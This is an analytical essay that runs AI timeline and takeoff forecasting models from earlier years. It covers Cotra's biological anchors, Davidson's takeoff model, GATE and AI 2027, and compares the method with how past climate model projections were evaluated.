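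The model's budget projections can also be checked against frontier training compute. In the 2010 run, a developer can afford about 1.6×10^26 FLOP in 2025, and the two 2016 runs give 5×10^25 and 1.2×10^27. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26, so all three are within a factor of ten. This match overstates the model's accuracy, because the starting budgets were guesses made with the outcome known and the spending trend dates from 2020. With spending held at $1 million, the 2010 run falls more than 500-fold short of Grok 4. That run also starts at 10^22 FLOP, which was far more than any researchers were using and 20,000 times what AlexNet used two years later. Much of the real growth came from developers starting to spend money that the run assumes they would have spent in 2010.

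### Why the date stays near 2050

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy defend the model by claiming that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky wrote that line himself, so it is not evidence of what Cotra found. The illustrative runs do give similar dates, with 2048 from 2010, 2040 to 2054 from 2016, and 2050 from 2020. This is a good result by the test for Platt's law, because the forecast date stays roughly the same when the model is run from different years.

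But the method makes the result almost inevitable. Let v be the vantage date. Converting the requirement back to v multiplies it by 2^((2020 − v)/h), and projecting it forward again to year t multiplies it by 2^(−(t − v)/h). Together these give

R × 2^((2020 − v)/h) × 2^(−(t − v)/h) = R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

and v has dropped out. The requirement in 2048 is the same whether the run starts in 2010 or 2020. Chip prices follow a fairly steady trend, and the spending rule is the same in every run, so there is little left that could move the date. An analyst who reports that the model "would have said 2050 in 2010" has mostly rediscovered that the 2020 inputs give 2050.

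The cancellation works only if the analyst uses the same halving time in both directions. The converted requirement is very sensitive to the halving time. Going back ten years multiplies the requirement by 10 with a three-year halving time, by 32 with two years and by about 180 with the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured, so the 2010 requirement could be 10^36, 3×10^36 or 2×10^37 FLOP. With the eight months that Epoch AI later estimated for language models, the factor is about 33,000. Converting back at 16 months, but assuming a 2010 forecaster would expect a halving only every three years, gives 2054. Using eight months in both directions gives 2034, and using it only for the conversion gives 2064.

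### Estimating the requirement afresh

The alternative is to ask what requirement a forecaster would have chosen at the vantage date, without knowledge from 2020. Brains have not changed, so perhaps someone using biological anchors twenty years before Cotra would have reached much the same figures.

This is nearly true for the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky recalls that around 2006 someone on the internet added up the computation done by all brains before modern humans and got roughly 10^43 operations, though he says he remembers only that it was "10^40-something". Cotra's median estimate is 10^41.

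The lifetime anchor does worse. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so Moravec's 10^13 operations a second gives 10^22 operations over a lifetime, and Kurzweil's 2×10^16 gives 2×10^25. Cotra's median is 500 times the larger figure and a million times the smaller. Part of the difference comes from her tenfold correction, which she based partly on AlphaStar, which appeared in 2019.

The remaining anchors, which are the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, could not have been calculated. Together they hold 75% of the weight, and all four need an estimate of how much data a network of a given size can use. Cotra took this estimate from scaling laws, which are measurements of how performance improves with size, data and compute. Researchers had published these only shortly before she wrote. So the claim holds for about a tenth of the model's weight.

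A 2010 forecaster using the older estimates would have faced a very wide range. With the budget from the illustrative run, Moravec's figure for a lifetime is already affordable in 2010, while Kurzweil's becomes affordable in 2019 and the evolutionary total of 10^43 in 2079.

Yudkowsky offers a way to choose between them, although he calls it a clever argument for people who insist on using biology. He suggests that in 1960 people knew so little about designing minds that, given an unlimited computer, the way to build AGI with the fewest operations might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43. By 2020 they knew gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and this had cut the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. He expects later knowledge to reduce it further, towards the computation needed to run one brain.

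Ten orders of magnitude over 60 years is a halving about every 22 months on average, close to Cotra's rate. But the average includes a jump from one method to another, and the forecaster's estimate for 2010 depends on whether they think the jump has already happened. Yudkowsky argues that only a handful of leading researchers could have known a few years in advance that gradient descent would win.

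### Yudkowsky's backtest

Yudkowsky tests the model's conversion factor on Go and language. The model implies that 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times its compute. It also implies that researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the compute, using older network designs and nothing invented after 2017. He puts the implied gain over the whole period from 2006 to 2021 at about 50-fold.

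The arithmetic roughly follows from Cotra's rate. Two years is about one halving, which gives the factor of two for GPT-2. For Go, the ten years from 2006 to 2016 give a factor of 10 at a three-year halving time and 32 at two years, so he could have allowed the model a somewhat larger factor. That wouldn't have changed his view, since he doubts that any modest multiple would have been enough.

Nobody ran the experiment, so his doubt rests on history. If programmers in 2006 had no good way to use 50 times the compute, the compute requirement for 2006 methods was infinite, or at least far more than 50 times the modern requirement.

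Cotra replies that her definition gives a well-funded team, about the size of AlphaGo's, two to five years to make the old methods work. The team can buy compute, data and low-skilled labour at the starting year's prices, with a budget that may exceed all the money in the world. The compute requirement is the amount the team would buy under its cheapest workable plan. Cotra admits that the definition is convoluted and says it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought. Under this definition, she thinks a good team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute.

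Cotra's definition keeps the backtest from refuting the model, but it also makes the model harder to test. A team that begins in 2006 has until 2011 to develop new methods, and by then other researchers were training fairly deep networks on graphics cards. A team that begins in 2010 has until 2015, a period that includes AlexNet and most of the ingredients of AlphaGo. So "2010 methods" in Cotra's sense are much closer to the methods of 2015, developed by people with ample hardware, which makes a modest conversion factor more believable. But nobody can look up the requirement for a past year, because it depends on what an imaginary team would have discovered.

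Kokotajlo guessed at another reply, that the halving time is an average over many tasks and progress on some will have been much faster. This is reasonable for Go or GPT-2 on its own, but less so for the model as a whole, which depends on the rate for one task that nobody has yet done.

### What chess shows

Chess is one field where people have run old and new programs on different amounts of hardware. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano used graphs by Hippke to compare Fritz, the 1995 champion, with the modern program Stockfish 8. He chose Stockfish 8 over later versions that include a neural network because he wanted to measure only the compute used while playing.

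Modern software cut the compute needed to win at the 1995 standard of play about 50-fold, but modern hardware cut the cost by far more than 1,000-fold. By that measure, software mattered several times less than hardware, even though investment in software had grown much faster. At the 2015 standard, which the old program basically could not reach, software looked far more important.

The 50-fold gain over about twenty years means the compute needed halved every three and a half years, a little slower than Cotra assumed. Like Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, this is a backward-looking rate. A hindcast from 2010 needs the forward-looking rate, which in chess had no finite value in practice.

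Charlie Steiner, another commenter, used a toy formula to show why the two rates can diverge. Evidence from chess suggests that a fixed program's rating rises ever more slowly as compute grows exponentially. Suppose the rating equals log(log(compute)) plus a software contribution that grows steadily with time t, and that compute grows exponentially, so that log(compute) = t. The rating is then log(t) + t, which rises at the rate 1/t + 1, where 1/t comes from hardware and 1 from software. Hardware contributes more than software while t is below 1, and less after that. The units are arbitrary, and Steiner did not claim the formula fits other fields, but it shows how a single exchange rate between algorithms and compute can work for years and then stop working.

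Shulman pointed out that the dependence runs in both directions, because new algorithms often do badly on old hardware. Steiner replied that this isn't true of chess, where modern Stockfish beat historical programs given the same resources, on hardware going back to the point where machines had too little memory to load it.

None of this settles what happens with neural networks, where larger runs of the same kind of program have kept producing better results for over a decade. If transformative AI only requires scaling up the methods that worked in 2020, the conversion factor between 2016 and 2020 may be modest, since the methods of both years belong to one family. But that family began to work between 2010 and 2016, so chess gives good reason to distrust any factor for converting back to 2010, whether 10 or 180.

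### A soft upper bound

Karnofsky thinks much of this criticism misreads the model's result. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he treats it as a soft upper bound, a date by which transformative AI has probably arrived, whether or not by the route described. He quotes the reasoning from Cotra's report that once developers can afford one expensive route, somebody will plausibly have used either that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, a new paradigm would make AI arrive before the model's date without making the model wrong. Karnofsky defends the same reading in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, where he also agrees with most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out.

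Cotra agreed that her estimates should in principle be conservative, because they cover only one path among many. But she also saw distortions in the other direction, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. Some of her technical advisers still thought her probabilities were too low. She expected the model to be too optimistic about near dates such as 2025, because data, testing or regulation might cause delays even when the compute was affordable. She expected it to be too pessimistic about dates like 2075, since people would probably have found a different path by then.

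Yudkowsky objects that the bound holds only if the expensive route works. In 2021 he suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of the day, would level off not far above GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky replied that he didn't expect the exact design to work either, but that something close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades of extra research. Systems have since gone well past GPT-4, but developers changed their training methods as well as the systems' size, so this doesn't show what scaling up the 2020 design and training methods alone would have achieved.

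Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy complains that he is inconsistent in calling the 2050 estimate predictably too late while denying that it is an upper bound. He concedes "some justice to that" and separates his claims. He thinks the method tells us very little about when AI will arrive, and he believes for other reasons that it will come sooner.

Reading the model's output as an upper bound changes what a hindcast can test. AI arriving in 2030 would count against the 2010 run if 2048 is a central estimate, but not if it is an upper bound. Only AI failing to arrive by well after 2048 would count against the bound. A bound can also be correct but too loose to be useful. A 2010 forecaster who held spending and algorithms constant would have had a bound of 2118, which almost any outcome satisfies.

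Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree less about running the model from much earlier dates than their exchange suggests. Karnofsky writes that if he or Cotra had been talking to Moravec in 1990, they would not have made estimates like the 2020 ones, because there wasn't enough information for that to make much sense. The anchors support his point, since even a forecaster in 2010 or 2016 would have needed information from 2020 to set most of the compute requirement.

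## Running takeoff models from earlier dates

Davidson built his 2023 takeoff model on Cotra's, so running it from 2010 or 2016 raises all the problems of her compute requirement and adds new ones. He kept her idea of a compute requirement that falls as algorithms improve. He explains his two main changes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about his report. Cotra extended past trends in chip prices and algorithms, whereas Davidson makes both depend on research spending. He also lets AI do part of the work, including AI research, before it can do all of it.

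### How Davidson's model works

The simulation tracks software quality, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run. At each time step, it does the following:

1. Multiply the three quantities to get effective compute, measured in FLOP with 2020 methods.
2. Convert effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best guess, 10^32 FLOP is enough for 20% and 10^36 for 100%. The ratio between these thresholds, here 10,000, is the effective FLOP gap.
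3. Work out how much automation adds. If AI performs a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − x). AI can also do its own tasks in far greater quantity than people did, which raises the multiplier to at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8. The same formula applies to research.
4. Turn research into progress. Each doubling of total research spending to date doubles FLOP per dollar about five times and software quality about 1.25 times.
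5. Update spending, which grows with the economy and with the fraction of it that goes to AI.
6. Repeat with the new values.

Investment also starts growing faster at a point Davidson calls "wake up", when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Spending on hardware research then grows 17% a year instead of about 4%, and spending on software research grows 25% instead of about 20%. The fraction of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap.

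Some tasks need machines, which limits the gains from AI. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment would raise GDP about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In the full simulation, AI takes about 12 years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100% with human investment alone, and about 5 years with automation.

### What a forecaster could have supplied

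The table lists what the model needs beyond Cotra's compute requirement, and what a forecaster could have used at each vantage date.

| Input | Davidson's value | 2010 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could automate | Below 1% | No estimate, presumably near zero | No estimate, presumably near zero |
| Spending on the largest run | Grows faster after wake-up | Nothing | Chip counts in papers |
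| Returns to hardware research | 5 doublings per doubling of spending | Price records, but no ready estimate | The same |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 doublings per doubling of spending | No data on algorithmic progress | Grace's 2013 study, mostly outside machine learning |
| Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 | 10 to 100, from brain sizes | 10 to 100, from brain sizes |

Davidson inferred the share of tasks that AI had automated from the size of the AI market, which estimates put at $10 billion to $100 billion. He estimated that AI would have to add about $500 billion a year to GDP to have automated 1% of tasks. An analyst who applied the same reasoning to 2010 or 2016 would get a share close to zero. The analyst would also have to weight tasks by their value in the chosen year, because Davidson's weights are from 2020.

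The gap is harder to reconstruct for 2016, because much of the evidence for it didn't exist then. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that AI might need two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which suggests a gap of five orders of magnitude. Extrapolations of language-model scores also suggest that AI will master some tests with about 10,000 times less compute than others.

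The older evidence is about brains. People with brains 10% larger score about 5 IQ points higher on average, and Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", estimates that a brain ten times larger would add 120 points. A gain that large would be enough to cross the gap and would take 10 to 100 times the training compute. Comparisons between chimpanzees and humans give similar estimates.

A forecaster in 2010 could therefore have reached a gap of about 100. With that gap, Davidson's rough calculation from human investment gives a takeoff of two to three years instead of eight. Davidson thinks brain comparisons understate the gap because AI may be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others.

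Later knowledge could also enter through the simulation's random draws. Davidson discards any draw that implies AI can already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowers the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. This check is based on the AI of the early 2020s, so a hindcast from 2016 would have to repeat it with the much smaller training runs of that year.

The economics is less of a problem. Davidson took his growth equations from a standard family of economic models, and he says his treatment of automation is perhaps closest to the economist Robin Hanson's work from 2000. Someone in 2010 could have written down the economic half of the model, but would have had little reason to make automation depend on training compute.

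### Why the early years say little about feedback

The multiplier in the third step is 1 when x is zero, whether the formula is 1/(1 − x) or 1/(1 − x)^3. So until AI can automate some tasks, the simulation only projects software, chip prices and spending forward, and feedback has no effect on its output.

With Davidson's best guesses, the model's code sets the automated share to exactly zero until effective compute reaches 10^30 FLOP. The share then rises to 5% at about 4×10^30 and 10% at about 1.4×10^31. The calculation below uses these thresholds to illustrate how long the feedback stays hidden. It is not a published hindcast.

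Suppose effective compute starts at 10^21 FLOP in 2016, roughly the scale of that year's largest runs, and grows tenfold a year. Half of this growth, on a logarithmic scale, comes from research and half from larger budgets. Automation speeds up the research half by a factor of 1/(1 − x) with weak feedback and 1/(1 − x)^3 with strong feedback. Between thresholds, the automated share x rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The table shows how many years after 2016 each version reaches a given level.

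| Effective compute (FLOP) | Tasks AI can automate | No feedback | Weak feedback | Strong feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 0% | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.4×10^31 | 10% | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| 10^32 | 20% | 11.0 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| 5×10^33 | 50% | 12.7 | 12.2 | 11.5 |
| 10^36 | 100% | 15.0 | 13.1 | 11.6 |

The three versions are identical for nine years. Takeoff, from 20% to 100% of tasks, then lasts 4 years without feedback, 2.2 years with weak feedback and 0.9 years with strong feedback. An analyst could match the whole record from 2016 to 2025 exactly and still be unable to tell which takeoff to expect. The last rows are not forecasts, because the calculation ignores diminishing returns to research and budget limits.

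Even after automation begins, the difference would be hard to measure at first. When the strong version reaches 20%, it has only about 1.7 times the effective compute of the weak version, while Epoch AI's least certain estimates of training compute could be wrong by a factor of 30.

The code also ties the early thresholds to the gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds. If an analyst keeps the 20% threshold at 10^32 FLOP but raises the 100% threshold to 10^39, the threshold where automation starts falls from 10^30 to about 3×10^28. Raising the estimate for the hardest tasks therefore also lowers it for the easiest ones, for no stated reason. Early data on automation would partly test this choice of curve.

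The early record does test the rule for investment, which does badly from 2010. The rule assumes that investment keeps growing at its existing pace until wake-up. In a rough calculation, if compute keeps doubling every 21 months, as it did before 2010, and software quality doubles every two and a half years, as Davidson assumes, effective compute reaches the 6% threshold only in the late 2060s. But developers greatly increased their budgets in the 2010s, when AI could automate almost nothing. If the calculation starts from 2016 and uses the faster compute trend visible by then, a doubling every 5.3 months, it gives about 2029, assuming budgets have no limit. Davidson admits that his assumptions about investment are "hacky".

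### Checks on Davidson's model and GATE

Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and ran its simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists four analyses: 10,000 random draws of the inputs, the same exercise with lower compute requirements, a ranking of the inputs by importance, and a comparison of scenarios. It does not describe any of them as a comparison with earlier years.

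Davidson's report includes one historical argument against his own result. AI took decades to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best at chess, Go and checkers, so a model in which AI surpasses people in most valuable tasks within ten years deserves suspicion. He suggests in reply that investment in those games grew more slowly, that AI was not speeding up its own development, and that older methods may have improved more slowly than machine learning. The range from amateur to champion may also be wider than the range among people who are paid for their work. He calls this a very important topic for further investigation. Because AI was not contributing to its own development, the games provide little evidence about the effects of such feedback.

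Epoch AI later built its own model, described in *GATE* (2025). It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and economic growth. A major difference from Davidson's approach is that the simulation works out how much to invest instead of following a rule set by hand. It also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid investment more expensive. The abstract presents *GATE* as a way to explore scenarios and doesn't mention a test against past years.

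*GATE* could face a harder test on past data than Davidson's model because it predicts investment, which an analyst can compare with the record. But the main dispute about it concerns later stages, and data from before AI did much research cannot settle it. In review comments that Epoch AI published, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt praised *GATE*'s account of how revenue from automation pays for new chip factories, but objected that the model makes "fatal assumptions" which amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. Its fast scenario, at the 95th percentile, was also much slower than his own median.

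### The AI 2027 model run backwards

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal examined the code and equations of the *AI 2027* timeline model and ran it backwards over past data. *AI 2027* is a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its timeline model, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

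The simpler version of the model extends the time horizon at which AI succeeds on 80% of tasks, as measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. It starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and doubles in 4.5 months. Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance to a constant doubling time and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ the first doubling time and α the reduction, titotal's equation for the horizon after time t amounts to

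H(t) = H₀ × 2^n, where n = ln(1 − αt/T₀) / ln(1 − α)

The horizon becomes infinite at t = T₀/α, which is 45 months with these values. The starting horizon doesn't affect this date. A Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035 for the superhuman coder.

This makes it easy to hindcast the curve roughly. If someone had used it in February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, with the seven-month doubling time that METR later found for 2019 to 2025, it would have predicted an infinite horizon 70 months later, at the end of 2024. That prediction clearly failed, but the test isn't entirely fair, because seven months is an average over years in which progress may have sped up. A first doubling time of 12 months moves the date to early 2029. Nobody was measuring time horizons in 2019, so a forecaster could not have chosen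 between these values.

The model also has a feedback term that speeds up research as AI improves. Research speed is measured relative to 2024 and starts at about 1.1, because AI tools already help researchers. It rises exponentially with progress towards a higher value when superhuman coders arrive. When titotal ran the simulation backwards in time, the speed fell to about 0.6 in 2022. He concluded that the model implies progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although going from 0.6 to 1.1 is an 83% increase. Both figures are well above Jurkovic's own estimate that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

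The formula lets the speed fall below 1. A defender could argue that it shouldn't, because researchers without useful AI tools still work at normal speed. With a floor at 1, the gain since 2022 would be about 10%, within Jurkovic's range. But titotal calculates that if the formula gave 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025, the speed on reaching superhuman coders would be only 1.17, so feedback would hardly matter. The backward run shows that a single exponential cannot fit both the past and the forecast, but it doesn't show how quickly the speed will rise.

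The test was possible because this feedback term is active at every date. Davidson's feedback term is zero below a threshold, so running his model from an earlier date would not provide a comparable test.

titotal then compared the forecasters' median curves with METR's measurements. The superexponential curve, once the feedback sped it up further, did not match the earlier data. The "exponential" curve came closer but also became superexponential through the feedback. He assumed that most of the data would fall within the model's 80% range, but thought they should lie nearer the middle.

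Even with a better fit, the forecast would still have been uncertain. He fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. One curve reaches an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months then.

The scenario's website also showed a curve that the model had not produced. The curve ran close to the results of past AI systems, and members of the team later presented a new system's result as consistent with it. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. The graph's caption said each doubling was 15% easier, while the code used 10%. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better.

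The forecasters preferred a second version, which starts from RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. In their write-up they fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates they chose themselves. titotal found that an unrestricted fit put the scores close to their ceiling already, a result he did not believe either. The later steps are direct guesses about how long AI will take to acquire further skills, such as handling larger software projects, so they cannot be checked against past data.

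Lifland replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the team. They agreed to correct the graph, said they might drop RE-Bench, and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that more validation against data would be good, but said it was not feasible in a model that included all the highly relevant factors. They defended adjusting estimates by judgement and called their model the "least bad" available. Lifland said they had not had time to study the criticism of the feedback term closely and that the speedup seemed intuitively reasonable, so the reply did not answer the criticism based on the backward run.

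*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal demands too close a match with past data in several places. For the feedback term, however, he checked it against the forecasters' own estimate of recent progress, a much weaker demand than a close fit to every early system.

By June 2025 Lifland had released an update with medians of 2029 and 2030 for its two versions, and a 25% to 40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. It added uncertainty about how much each doubling speeds up, and a more detailed account of research labour. titotal welcomed the added uncertainty but noted that the update included no attempt to fit historical data. In most runs the superexponential growth now begins only at longer horizons, so early data are even less useful for testing it.

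## Telling wrong inputs from a wrong model

Many forecasters now expect transformative AI about twenty years before Cotra's 2020 median of roughly 2050. If they are right, her forecast may have failed because she gave a good model bad inputs or because the model itself was wrong. An unconditional hindcast cannot separate these causes, because the inputs are forecast too. A conditional hindcast uses the true later values of the model's inputs, so any large error that remains comes from the model's structure.

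Cotra's published forecast already serves as the unconditional version. The conditional version requires rerunning her model with the actual spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress since then.

### How climate scientists separated the two

Forecasts of global warming raise the same problem. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with what happened between publication and 2017. The researchers preferred old projections to ordinary hindcasts partly because modelers sometimes tune a climate model to the period that the hindcast covers.

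A projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because the modelers assumed the wrong emissions, which depend on economies and governments. Hausfather and colleagues therefore scored each projection twice. One score compares projected with actual warming over time. The other looks at how much warming the model produced for a given forcing, which is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other factors add to the climate system:

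implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

In a hypothetical case, a model projects 1.0°C of warming from a forcing increase of 2.0 W/m², but forcing rises by only 1.4 W/m² and the world warms by 0.7°C. The temperature forecast was 43% too high. The implied response to a doubling of carbon dioxide is the warming divided by the forcing increase, multiplied by 3.7 W/m², the forcing from a doubling. This gives 1.85°C for both the projection and the observations, so the physics was right.

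On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with the record, four had too much warming and three had too little. On implied response, 14 were consistent. Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, describes a 1970 projection by Mitchell that passed the unconditional test on temperature but failed the conditional test on implied response. It got the temperature about right because the model was too sensitive and the assumed forcing was too low, and the two errors offset each other.

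The correction works only if the assumed path of the input was not too different from the real one. In 1988 James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA ran one model on three emissions scenarios, and all three runs missed the observed temperature. After the correction, scenarios A and B passed but scenario C still failed. The physics was the same in all three, so the fault lies in the correction, which assumes that forcing changes fairly steadily. In scenario C, forcing stops rising after 2000.

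Roger Pielke Jr. commented under Schmidt's article that Hansen's forecasts simply "ran hot". That is true of scenarios A and B, and knowing that the physics was sound would be little help to someone who had planned around those temperatures.

### Cotra's inputs against the record

In his 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander blames most of Cotra's error on algorithmic progress, which he puts at 200% a year, compared with her 30%. He finds her close on spending and on the price of computing, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Cotra acknowledges in her report that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. Alexander attributes the gap to task difficulty, which he says changes the measured speed of progress about tenfold. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, while frontier tasks still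 left a lot of room for better methods.

Cotra's spending figures were a little high at first. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021, and $1 billion in 2025. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, cost about $50 million. But her figures also covered unreleased models, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much as public ones, so the real gap may be smaller.

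The figure 3.6 appears twice in the review. It is both the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected and the observed yearly growth in training compute before any gain from algorithms. The repetition is consistent with the review's other figures, though it looks like a slip. If the expected 3.6 includes a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, the expected growth in training compute was 2.8, compared with 3.6 observed. Multiplying the observed 3.6 by 3.0 for algorithms gives the review's total of 10.7, allowing for rounding. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

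### One input at a time

The next table is an illustrative calculation, not a published hindcast. It uses the shortened version of Cotra's model, with its single requirement of 10^35 FLOP and its cap on spending, and assumes a $1 billion run in 2025. Each row replaces one assumption with a rate close to the observed one and extends it into the future. The spending rate includes longer training runs, and the growth column covers the period from 2025 until spending reaches its cap.

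| Input changed | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 2050 |
| Spending grows 2.4-fold a year, not 1.4-fold | 4.0-fold | 2050 |
| FLOP per dollar grows 49% a year, not 32% | 2.7-fold | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 200% a year, not 26% | 5.6-fold | 2033 |
| All three | 10.7-fold | 2030 |

Faster spending speeds up growth but doesn't change the forecast date, because spending reaches its cap in 2031 instead of 2040 and further progress then depends on chips and algorithms. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress moves the date by 17 years, which supports Alexander's claim that correcting this one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to present views.

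However, seven of the 17 years come from assuming that the fast trend continues after 2026, when the record ends. If algorithms improve 200% a year until then and at Cotra's rate afterwards, the date is 2040.

Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve from their 2020 level. The limit was between two and five powers of ten, depending on the anchor, and three for the medium-horizon anchor, the one nearest 10^35. At a threefold gain a year, algorithms reach that limit in 2026. With the limit in place, correcting the algorithmic rate alone leaves the date at 2050, because the slower rate would have reached the limit at about the same time as the budget. Correcting all three inputs gives 2041. Moving the date from 2050 to 2030 also requires raising the limit, and nobody has observed its true value. The limit could count as an input or as part of the model's structure.

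### The rerun of Davidson's model

John Crox's rerun of Davidson's takeoff model, which gave AGI in 2030, is almost certainly one posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, because the model, data and answer all match. The post gives growth rates of about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original settings and about 12-fold for Epoch AI's data, a ratio of nearly five, but Alexander's figures give a ratio of three.

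The observed rates, 12 (four times three) and 10.7 (3.6 times three), barely differ. The forecast rates may differ because growth in these models is not constant. If Cotra's spending rises from $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion at the end of 2025, and algorithms halve the requirement every three years, her effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year. After that, spending doubles every two years and effective compute grows 2.4-fold a year. The forecast error therefore looks larger if a critic quotes the later rate than if a defender quotes the earlier one.

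The rerun changed more than the growth rates. The table shows the year in which AI could automate the whole economy in the interactive version of Davidson's model.

| Change | Date |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's numbers alone therefore move the date by about five years. The rest of the shift comes from cutting the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 FLOP. The lower figure rests on a guess that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Those systems are estimated to have used roughly 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, based partly on what developers' prices suggest about the size of their models. The rerun then adds most of the six powers of ten that Davidson's model has between 1% and 100% automation. The write-up calls the lower requirement the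 more debatable of the two changes. Davidson's requirement was the main thing in doubt, so a rerun that replaces it isn't a conditional hindcast of his model.

The headline date of 2030 is an average over three scenarios, which give 2026, 2027 to 2028, and 2035. The rerun calculated these dates in separate spreadsheets instead of the simulation. In the spreadsheets, most growth rates are manually set to slow down, and AI doesn't speed up research until about a year before full automation. The spreadsheets therefore leave out most of the feedback that distinguishes Davidson's model from Cotra's.

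Even the rerun's growth rate for research effort was fitted rather than measured. The rerun kept Davidson's equation, in which each doubling of research yields 1.25 doublings of software quality, and raised the growth of research effort to 2.4-fold a year so that the equation would reproduce the observed threefold yearly gain in software (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). A real test of the equation would start from measured research effort. If effort had grown only 60% a year, for example, the equation would give a 1.8-fold gain instead of the observed threefold, and the model's structure would have failed the test.

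### Different dates from one spreadsheet

If a model's structure is informative, reasonable people who disagree about the inputs should still get roughly similar answers. Cotra's model does not do this very well. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her distribution for the compute requirement covers more than 20 powers of ten, and doubts that the report's arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. Crossing 20 powers of ten takes about 54 years at the 2.4-fold yearly growth in the shortened model and about 19 years at 10.7-fold, so the choice of anchor matters less when growth is faster.

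Kokotajlo recalls that he set each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to the value he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. He has also said that changing only the compute requirement is enough. A critic asked why, if the method gives 2030 or 2050 equally well, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions. But he agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said that his own still play a central role.

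Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, revised the inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). His best guess was that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, whereas Cotra had assumed 2 to 3.5. He also assumed that a model could match the brain with about a third of the brain's computation, not the ten times she had assumed. He cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%. These changes moved the median to 2036, or to 2032 with more aggressive choices. His algorithmic rate works out to between 54% and 70% a year, far below the 200% that Alexander reports, so much of the earlier date came from the lower starting requirement.

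One of Hobbhahn's changes made the forecast later. He expected chip prices to improve more slowly than Cotra did. By the end of 2023, he thought he had been wrong because he had ignored the low-precision arithmetic that AI chips now use, and his median was 2030 or earlier, sooner than even his aggressive version had forecast.

Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest, went in the opposite direction and expected spending to grow slowly. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run of 2030 was $100 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 already cost half that.

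| Who chose the inputs | Main change | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | None | 2052 |
| Kokotajlo | Lower compute requirement | About 2030 |
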